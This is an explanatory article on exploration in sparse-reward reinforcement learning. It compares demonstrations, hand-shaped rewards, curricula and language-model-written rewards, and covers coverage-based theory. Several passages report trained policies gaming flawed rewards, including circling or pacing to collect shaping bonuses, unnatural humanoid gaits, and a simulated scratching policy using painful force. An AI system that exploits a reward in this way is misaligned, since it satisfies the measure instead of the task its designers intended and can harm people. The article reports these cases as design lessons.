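# Demonstrations as a guide to exploration in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and when they replace reward shaping

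## Sparse rewards and the problem of finding the first success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots and language models this way. The method only works if some trials earn a reward. If the only reward is for finishing the task, and an untrained program almost never finishes it by chance, then every trial scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one behaviour to another.

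Engineers have mostly dealt with this problem by hand, either writing intermediate rewards for partial progress or designing a curriculum of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. Another option is to use demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the behaviour. Whether they can replace hand-designed rewards and curricula depends a good deal on which part of the learning algorithm uses them.

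### The parts of a reinforcement learner

Take a robot arm at a table with one block on it. The task is to lift the block.

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the arm, the state holds the joint angles and speeds and the position of the block, an action is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second, and physics determines the transition rule. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state to success or time-out. In robosuite, a simulation toolkit that includes this lifting task, the default episode for a manipulation task lasts 1,000 steps at 20 commands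 a second, or 50 seconds.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays nearly always a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) uses a discount of 0.98 for a simulated arm. At that discount, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 36% of the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

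Many algorithms also train a critic, a function $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Each update moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$, so value spreads backwards from rewarded states. Once the critic assigns a high value to a raised block, it starts to assign high values to a firm grip on the block, and then to the hand position just before the grip. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

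An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's own episodes and throws them away after use. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from data that older policies or people produced. It stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. Nair's team built on an off-policy algorithm, so they could put a human's recording in the buffer in the same format as the robot's own experience.

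### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is given only when the agent completes the task or a large part of it. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a paper on training robots in fast simulation, uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the next state is a success and 0 otherwise. Nair and colleagues instead gave a robot arm a reward of −1 at every step until the object was within 5 cm of its target. An arm that never gets the object that close learns equally little from either reward.

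Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to produce a shaped, or dense, reward. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. The lifting task in robosuite has both a sparse and a shaped version. The sparse reward is 2.25 for a lifted cube and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward gives up to 1 for bringing the gripper near the cube, 0.25 for holding it and 1 for lifting it. Both have the same maximum, but the shaped reward also changes as the gripper approaches the cube, before it makes contact.

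A sparse reward is easier to write down than a hand-shaped one, and it rewards exactly what the engineer wants, whereas a hand-shaped reward can steer training into a mediocre solution. The drawback of a sparse reward is that the agent has to search for its first success.

### How long a random search takes

The agent does not start learning until that first success. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains that, in one common algorithm, a critic that starts at zero everywhere stays at zero until the first rewarded episode. How soon learning starts therefore depends on how soon the agent succeeds by chance.

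Suppose that lifting the block takes exactly 10 steps, and that at each step only one of the arm's 5 possible motions is right. Any wrong motion makes the episode fail. An arm that moves at random succeeds with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, or once in 9,765,625 episodes on average. At ten seconds an episode, that is about three years of continuous trying for each success.

If the arm instead has two joints with 5 options each, and both must be right, there are 25 combinations per step. Random behaviour then succeeds once in $25^{10}$ episodes, or roughly 95 trillion, which raises the time needed from three years to thirty million years. With $k$ options per joint, $d$ joints and $T$ steps, the count is $k^{dT}$, so the exponent includes both the action dimension (the number of separate values the policy must output at each step) and the length of the task. Nair and colleagues say the same of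 robots in general, that finding a non-zero reward gets exponentially harder as either increases.

A policy that picks the right motion 80% of the time completes all 10 steps in $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of episodes. That is too unreliable for practical use, but it is about a million times better than chance at finding the first successes.

| Behaviour over 10 steps | Chance per episode | Average episodes per success |
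|---|---|---|
| One joint, random | 1 in $5^{10}$ | 9.8 million |
| Two joints, random | 1 in $25^{10}$ | 95 trillion |
| One joint, right 80% of the time | 10.7% | 9 |
| Two joints, each right 80% of the time | 1.2% | 87 |

The last row shows the limits of the result in the third. The head start shrinks as joints are added, unless the policy's accuracy on each joint improves enough to compensate, but it shrinks far more slowly than the random arm's chance of success.

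Theorists call this construction the combination lock. The textbook version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each, and random exploration needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to reach the reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an expected wait of $2^N$ episodes for a similar puzzle of size $N$, or more than a quadrillion episodes when $N = 50$.

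The lock is a harder problem on paper than in a laboratory, partly because random guessing is not the only way to explore. A learner that remembers which motions it has tried at each step, and tries new ones, opens the toy lock after at most 40 failures, since each of the 10 steps has only 4 wrong options. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves bounds for algorithms of this sort that grow polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of the task. But those bounds also grow with the number of distinct states, and an arm with continuous joint angles hardly ever visits the same state twice. The deep-learning algorithms in common use mostly explore by adding random noise to their actions.

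Real dynamics are also smoother than this model. Many different motions bring a gripper closer to a block, and the next motion can correct an overshoot. As a result, many action sequences succeed, whereas the model allows only one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how far ordinary benchmarks are from the worst case. They computed complete state tables for 155 deterministic environments, all of them video games or grid worlds. For each action, they calculated the average return from taking it and then acting at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

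So random behaviour is often more informative than the lock example suggests. It is less clear whether this holds for robots. The 155 environments offer between 3 and 18 discrete actions, which is far simpler than controlling a body with dozens of joints. In a lifting task, reaching tolerates imprecision, but gripping is lock-like because the fingers must close in the right place at the right moment. Nair and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and carry it to a point in the air. Without demonstrations, the learner never succeeded, even with hindsight experience replay, a technique that relabels a failed episode as a successful attempt at whatever it did reach. Random actions produced a grasp too rarely for the relabelling to help.

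### Demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A demonstration is a recorded attempt at the task, consisting of a sequence of states and, usually, the actions taken in them. Nair's team collected 100 demonstrations from a person steering the simulated arm in virtual reality. A reference trajectory is a sequence of states to follow that may have no actions. The standard example is motion capture of a person walking, which records the positions of the limbs over time but no motor commands. A robot with different proportions may be physically unable to reproduce the motion.

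Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, reserve "learning from demonstrations" for methods that turn state-only recordings into a reward, while Nair's team uses it as a synonym for imitation learning in general.

The simplest use of demonstrations with actions is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning and nothing more. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated action as probable as possible in each demonstrated state:

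$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

It needs no reward and no exploration, which accounts for much of its popularity in robotics.

The classic weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. The training data cover only states that the demonstrator visited, so a small mistake can take the cloned policy to a slightly unfamiliar state, where another mistake is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, under which a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, has the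 expert label the states it reaches with the right action, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes can then grow linearly in $T$, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, but the expert must be available throughout training.

Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is in general. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the logarithmic loss above can be independent of the task's length, if the total reward stays bounded and one policy serves every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply that such results depend on matching the expert more exactly than continuous actions allow. For smooth, deterministic policies, they construct control problems where the error grows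 exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. These are worst cases, and Foster's team saw no growth with length when they trained clones of a simulated walker, which has continuous actions.

Roboticists have settled on a partial fix called action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and executes some or all of them before receiving a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-policy effort of recent years uses it. They attribute part of the benefit to smaller compounding errors and part to an effect like averaging over several models.

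In Nair's block-stacking experiments, which predate chunking in its current form, cloning alone stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts and three blocks in 1%. The second placement took the same number of steps as the first, so if it had been an independent repeat, the success rate for three blocks would have been about 42%. Some of the shortfall may come from the third block being harder to place, but the pattern is what compounding error would produce.

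A 1% success rate, though far too low for a finished product, is a very good starting point for exploration, provided that later training does not eliminate it.

### Demonstrations as a bias on exploration

An inductive bias for exploration is anything that makes a learner try some behaviours before others, before it has received any reward for the task itself. Hand-written shaping is one example, since it draws the gripper towards the block before the gripper has lifted any block, and a curriculum is another. Li and colleagues argue that demonstrations are also such a bias, and that they become more useful as bodies and environments get more complex, because hand-shaped rewards become brittle and undirected exploration fails. The toy calculation supports the claim about exploration. The claim about shaping still needs evidence, because Li and colleagues assert it in a survey without measuring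 it.

A demonstration can supply such a bias at four places in the learner.

- The policy update. The algorithm adds a cloning term that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions, so that the arm's random variations happen around a plausible grasp. This needs recordings with actions.
- The replay buffer. Demonstrated transitions sit beside the learner's own, and the critic trains on successful lifts before the arm has performed one. This needs actions too, and rewards for the recorded steps.
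- The starting states. The simulator begins some episodes partway through a demonstration, say with the fingers already around the block. In the toy model, starting two steps from the end leaves 25 sequences to search instead of 9.8 million. This needs a simulator, or a patient technician, that can put the world into a chosen state.
- The reward. The algorithm pays the policy at every step for resembling the recording. States are enough for this, so reference trajectories will do.

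These methods can be combined freely. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, describes the classical approach as putting demonstrations in the replay buffer and adding an imitation loss. Nair and colleagues did both and also restarted episodes from demonstrated states.

Using demonstrations to guide exploration differs from pure imitation, where the target is the demonstrator's behaviour. As Foster and colleagues define the problem, an imitation learner sees no reward and aims to do about as well as the expert. A learner that uses demonstrations only to explore still learns from the task reward, and can use much worse demonstrations. In one of Nair's tasks, the arm had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The combined method still learned a clearly better policy than cloning did.

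Imitating demonstrations and using them to guide exploration are not always clearly distinct. A reward for resembling the demonstrations can be the whole objective or, as Li and colleagues note, a regularising term beside a task reward that dominates. The same ambiguity arises in the policy update. A cloning term kept throughout training ties the policy to the demonstrator, and Nair's team warns that the policy then cannot improve much on the demonstrations. If the aim is exploration, the demonstrations' influence has to weaken once the learner finds something better.

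## Hand-written shaping rewards and curricula

Like demonstrations used to guide exploration, hand-written intermediate rewards are meant to help the learner reach its first success without dictating what it does afterwards. One family of shaping rewards provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Most shaping rewards in robotics lie outside that family, and engineers usually combine them with easier training tasks and many other adjustments to the simulator.

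### How an engineer shapes a reward

For an arm that has to lift a block, a typical shaped reward adds up four terms at every step:

$$r = w_1\, e^{-d^2/\sigma} + w_2\,[\text{block in grip}] + w_3 \min(h/h^*,\, 1) - w_4\, \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards reaching and rises towards 1 as $d$, the distance in metres from gripper to block, shrinks. The second is a fixed bonus for every step on which the fingers hold the block. The third grows with the block's height $h$ up to a target height $h^*$. The last penalizes abrupt changes between consecutive motor commands, because jerky motion strains real hardware.

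Each term can go wrong. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the reaching term is 0.37 at 10 cm and about one hundred-billionth at 50 cm, so an arm that starts half a metre away gets almost no more guidance than a sparse reward would give. If $w_4$ is too large, the arm earns the most reward by keeping still. In the running reward that Jeon, Heim and colleagues wrote for a simulated humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, the weights range from 0.0001 on motor torque to 100 on failures such as tipping over.

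Engineers find such weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent". *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report suboptimal results.

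### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, that rates how promising each state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a corridor has its goal four cells from the start, a limit of 100 steps, and a task reward of 10 for reaching the goal. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, each step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of +1 and each step away earns −1. A learner that walks straight to the goal collects a total shaping reward of 4, and so does one that goes back and forth on the way, because the rewards for its extra steps cancel out.

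Now suppose the engineer gives a reward of +1 for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for a step back. Pacing between the first two cells until time runs out earns 50, while walking straight to the goal earns 14. The best policy paces for 96 steps and uses the last four to reach the goal.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With potential-based shaping | With a bonus for approach only |
|---|---|---|---|
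| Walks straight to the goal | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Paces for 96 steps, then walks to the goal | 10 | 14 | 62 |
| Paces until time runs out | 0 | 4 | 50 |

The middle column is the task reward plus 4 in every row. This holds in the last row only if the potential is treated as zero once an episode ends, even by time-out. Otherwise a learner that stopped one cell short of the goal would score 3 more than one that ended back at the start, although both failed.

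In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and reach a goal. They first rewarded riding towards the goal without punishing riding away from it. They report that, with this reward, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, seminar slides).

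The proof that potential-based shaping avoids this is short. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same cancellation occurs throughout the episode, leaving only the first and final terms. The final term is zero if the potential is zero after the episode, and in an endless task the factor $\gamma^T$ drives it to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) state in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. This preserves the ranking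 of all policies, including suboptimal ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. An engineer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. More changes to the reward are safe for one particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all those that preserve the task's optimal policies.

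Shaping rewards that cancel out still help because they arrive early. The learner in the corridor gets +1 on its first correct step, long before it has seen the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Adding a potential therefore amounts to replacing the zeros in an untrained critic with the engineer's guess at the values.

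### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem also holds when the guess is bad. For example, $\Phi$ could be set to plus the distance, which gives a shaping reward of $-1$ for every step towards the goal. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the learner has to find that policy while the shaping pushes it away from the goal.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, the return that the best policy would get from each state. With it, the best action in each state is apparent after a single step. An engineer who had that function would not need to train anything, so in practice potentials only approximate it. For a grid world where moves go astray 20% of the time, Ng's team used minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the steps remaining. When the agent also had to collect flags in order, they used a potential that rose with each flag.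 Researchers have also computed potentials from demonstrations.

Approximate learners can also struggle with shaping that is sound in theory. In a long corridor with the same potential and a discount of 0.98, an agent 100 cells from the goal earns 2.98 for a step closer and 1.02 for a step away. Beyond 49 cells, even a step away earns a positive reward. Later rewards offset this exactly, but a critic cannot estimate them accurately midway through training. Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted form could make training unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 inside the shaping term, which technically gives up the guarantee.

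Their experiment tested how much potential-based shaping helps with a complicated body. The policy controlled the 10 leg joints of a simulated MIT Humanoid. They compared a baseline reward, the baseline plus three ordinary shaping terms (for an upright torso, body height and joint alignment), and the baseline plus the same terms in potential form, with ten training runs each. The potentials sped up learning only marginally, whereas earlier studies in grid worlds and other simple systems had reported much faster learning.

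The clearer benefit was that the potential versions were less sensitive to tuning. When Jeon's team varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, large weights on the ordinary terms made the policy satisfy those terms at the expense of the running task, while results with the potential versions changed much less. The ordinary height term also held the body at 0.596 m, close to the 0.60 m the engineers picked by hand. With the same term in potential form, the robot ran with its body at 0.639 m. But the baseline already rewarded the robot at every step for matching a commanded speed, so the experiment is weak evidence about how potentials perform when the task reward is sparse.

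The theorem also does not cover most of the reward terms engineers add. A smoothness penalty depends on the actions, and a grip bonus is given again on every step the grip lasts. The robosuite lifting reward is of this second kind, and an arm that only hovers at the cube receives up to 1 of the possible 2.25 per step. Lifting is still the best policy, but if success ended the episode, the arm would get more reward by gripping the cube and holding it on the table until time ran out.

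### Local optima and misdesigned rewards

Even when the best policy is the intended one, training may not find it. Training can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse, although a quite different policy would do better. The hovering arm is close to a local optimum because it already gets 44% of the maximum, and closing the fingers adds only 0.25 while risking knocking the cube out of reach.

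*R2E* by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) shows that a hand-written shaping reward can improve on a sparse reward and still fall far short of what is possible. On a simulated task where an arm opens a cabinet, training with the sparse reward produced a score of 0. The shaping reward written by the benchmark's designers raised the score to 0.12, while a reward found by automated search raised it to 1.0.

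A reward can also give high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks whose hand-written walking reward combines upright posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 recorded attempts at walking and crawling by trained policies, 9 got more than 75% of the benchmark's success score, and the two human raters, both on the research team, judged all 9 unnatural. The team also scripted two policies by hand that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place. These earned comparable scores, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in training. In another benchmark, a policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on one point of the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

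### Curricula and environment shaping

Another way to make the first success easier to reach is a hand-designed curriculum, which starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder. The engineer can vary the goal, starting with a target near the gripper and moving it away. The dynamics can start out easier, for instance with less friction to overcome or weaker disturbances, and the setting can change from flat ground to rubble. A reverse curriculum varies the starting states, beginning near the goal and moving them farther away.

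The earlier toy lock, with 10 steps and 5 options at each, shows the saving. Suppose the learner is rewarded in stage one for getting the first step right, in stage two for getting the first two right, and so on. If it reliably repeats what it has learned, each stage has only one unknown step, which takes 5 attempts on average. The whole lock then takes about 50 episodes instead of 9.8 million. In general, the number of episodes falls from $k^{dT}$ to $T \cdot k^d$. The task length $T$ is no longer in the exponent, but the action dimension $d$ still is. With 20 joints, a single step of this lock would take 95 trillion attempts.

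The same arithmetic applies to a staged reward, given for each subgoal in turn. In both cases, an engineer has to know the stages and decide when the learner should move to the next one. A learner that moves too early is again searching for a success it cannot find.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, treat rewards and curricula as part of environment shaping, their term for every change that engineers make to a simulated task so that a standard algorithm can learn it. One example is changing the action space so that the policy outputs target positions instead of raw motor torques, and a conventional controller smooths the positions and computes the torques. Another is early termination, which ends an episode once the agent can no longer recover, so that the training data does not fill up with a fallen robot flailing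 on the floor.

To see how much these choices matter, Park's team removed one at a time from three tasks in a popular simulation suite. The tasks use a robot hand (Allegro), a humanoid and a four-legged robot (ANYmal). Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training set-up | Allegro hand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All design choices in place | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
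| Unshaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unshaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

The hand learned nothing from a sparse reward, but it also learned nothing from its shaped reward when it started every episode from the same state. The humanoid kept 69% of its score with a sparse reward but lost nearly all of it when it had to output raw torques. Varied goals were essential for the four-legged robot but a handicap for the hand. These results are hard to generalize, except that training depends on several design choices besides the reward. A team that replaces its shaping reward with demonstrations will still have to choose the actions, the observations and probably the termination rule.

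### Rewards written by language models

Part of the case against hand-written shaping has always been that it takes expert time, and language models have changed how much it takes. The best-known early system is Eureka, from 2023. It gives a language model the simulator's source code and a task description, and the model writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It then sends the model a summary of how each reward term changed during training and asks for a new batch. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments. Text2Reward, from the same period, matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

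Newer systems do better. Chang and colleagues gave the same language model, Qwen3-Max, to Eureka and to their own method, R2E, which assigns the model different roles (inventing new rewards, stabilising good ones, recombining them) and keeps a pool of the best rewards so far. Four of their tasks give the flavour:

| Task | Sparse reward | Human-written | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
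| Allegro hand turning an object | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Shadow hand turning an object | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |

These comparisons somewhat favor the machine-written rewards. The human-written reward is the one supplied with the benchmark, while R2E selected the best of 80 candidates using the same measure reported in the table. A human expert with 80 attempts and the same measure would presumably improve too, but few experts have the patience for that many attempts, a limit that doesn't apply to a language model.

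Much of the gain seems to come from simply searching over candidate rewards. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards, all eight candidates were valid programs, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports this run in a larger comparison that also tested 30 refinements to such systems and found that only four clearly helped.

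In one of its side experiments, the researchers checked before training whether each candidate reward scored a scripted expert's behaviour higher than random behaviour. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed. So a language model almost always writes a reward that gives good behaviour a high score once it has happened, but writing one that leads a learner to that behaviour from scratch is difficult.

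Long tasks are harder because the search has a sparse-reward problem of its own. If every candidate reward leads to a policy that never succeeds, the search cannot use the scores to choose between candidates. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, tested Eureka and a successor, REvolve, on stacking cubes in simulation, with the same Claude Opus model and time budget as their own system. Both scored 0, while HARBOR reached 88.5%. HARBOR's advantage was a set of human-written rules of thumb, which the model used to build a reward in stages, each switching on only after the previous one was complete. In a simpler pushing task, removing HARBOR's stored templates, references and heuristics cut successful reward designs from 9 in 10 to 2 in 10. A model can sometimes do without human knowledge about stages, however. Chang's team describe a two-handed lifting task where all of the first round's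 rewards failed completely, but the model still found a working one by analysing the failed programs.

Language models can also write curricula. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model proposes progressively harder environments. Parkour skills learned this way transferred to a real robot.

The remaining burden of reward search is mostly computation, because it requires repeated policy training. *RF-Agent* (2026) names this as the main limitation of its own method and of Eureka. In the *Bird's-Eye View* comparison, most searches trained 40 policies, and on HumanoidBench a search took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. That is a small burden compared with weeks of an engineer's time. The search also needs a simulator, since training 40 policies from scratch on a physical arm to compare rewards would be impractical.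 A finished policy can move to hardware with some loss of performance. HARBOR's cube-stacking policy, trained in the same simulator, succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts on a real robot.

Model-written rewards are weakest on tasks that specify how to move. A gait, for example, is much easier to recognise or record than to write as a formula. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, earning a high reward for forward motion. When they asked for a canter, a specific three-beat gait, the policy trained with Eureka's reward scored 0.8% on a measure of correct footfalls. Their own system, which uses a second model to identify what looks wrong in videos of each policy, scored 70.5%. However, in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji,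 Wei and colleagues, 2025), model-written rewards did slightly worse than a human-written one at walking on a simulated human body with 700 muscles.

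## Why reaching the right states reduces the search

Shaping rewards, curricula and demonstrations all help a learner spend more time in states that lead to success. Theorists measure this with the coverage coefficient. Their guarantees show how much trial and error a learner still needs once it has access to the right states, and when that access is not enough.

### The coverage coefficient

Let $d^*(s)$ be the share of its time that a good policy spends in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the learner's data, or of its starting states, that $s$ makes up. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

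$$C = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

It is also called the concentrability coefficient or the distribution mismatch coefficient. Suppose a good policy for the block-lifting arm spends 50% of its time reaching, 30% gripping and 20% lifting, and each phase is a single state.

| Starting states | Reaching | Gripping | Lifting | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start only | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite |
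| Mostly the normal start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 20 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Same mix as the good policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 |

In the second row, lifting makes up 20% of the good policy's time but only 1% of the starting states, so the ratio is 20. Useless extra states do little harm. Adding an equal number of them to the last row raises $C$ only to 2, whereas leaving out one necessary state makes $C$ infinite.

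### Training from a chosen restart distribution

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford proved an influential early guarantee of this kind. Their learner can start episodes from a distribution $\mu$ that the engineer chooses, so it does not have to reach every useful state by chance from the normal start.

Their argument uses the advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in state $s$. If $\eta$ is the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by

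$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*,\; a \sim \pi^*}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The average is taken over the states that the best policy visits, but the learner can only find and correct mistakes in states it visits itself. A policy can therefore look nearly perfect on its own data and still be far worse than the best policy.

The coverage coefficient closes this gap. Suppose that training from $\mu$ continues until no policy offers an average advantage above $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner visits. Then

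$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the identity above. The other arises because the learner moves away from its starting states, so only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its time is certain to follow the distribution $\mu$.

With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires $\varepsilon = 0.001$ if $C = 1$, and $\varepsilon = 0.00005$ if $C = 20$. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small amount of an improved policy into the current one at each update. The maximum number of updates grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the worse starting distribution could require 400 times as many. This bound does not depend on the number of states, which makes the algorithm attractive for large problems. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing $\mu$ from prior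 knowledge of the states an optimal policy tends to visit, and demonstrations supply such states directly.

### When good starting states are not enough

The guarantee assumes that the learner can always find a nearly optimal improvement to its current policy. If the learner chooses from a limited set of policies, such as those one neural network can represent, the set may not contain that improvement. Theorists call a set "policy complete" if, for each policy in it and each time step, it also contains a policy that makes the best choice at that step, assuming the original policy acts afterwards. A much weaker condition, realizability, only requires the set to contain the best policy.

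Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that realizability is not enough for conservative policy iteration or for policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), which trains the last step first and works backwards. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, shows that the problem extends to other algorithms. Li constructs tasks with two actions per step and a coverage coefficient of at most 4 for every possible policy. On these tasks, any deterministic algorithm that picks a policy from the given set still needs a number of episodes exponential in the task's length $H$.

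The tasks are hard because the learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot recognise where it is. Restarting partway through also gives no useful signal unless the learner guesses a long run of the remaining actions correctly. Under a stricter condition, where $\mu$ covers every state that any single action can lead to, Li shows that the exponent falls from order $H$ to order $\sqrt{H}$.

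These results concern restarts that supply states but not actions. In Li's tasks, the best action depends only on the time step, so one successful demonstration that included actions would reveal the solution.

A learner might also try to find good starting states itself. The coverability of a task is the smallest $C$ that any distribution could achieve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that low coverability is not enough to make learning efficient for methods that only search over policies, even if they can query a simulator at any state and action. Methods that learn values can exploit low coverability under a strong assumption about the critic, according to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). Being given good starting states therefore matters most for learners without a critic.

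### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Setting the world to an arbitrary state usually requires a simulator. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gets a similar effect by having an existing policy, the guide, act for the first $h$ steps of each episode before the learner takes over. The guide can be a policy cloned from demonstrations or a hand-written controller. At first it acts for most of the episode. Whenever the guide and learner together perform well enough, $h$ is reduced, until the learner acts alone.

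For comparison, they adapt a 1993 result about ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner follows its value estimates most of the time and acts at random otherwise. If those estimates start at zero, the learner needs about $2^H$ episodes to open a two-action combination lock, as does any other method that acts uniformly at random while its estimates are all zero. The result does not apply to optimistic algorithms, which favor the least-explored options, but these are hard to implement with neural networks.

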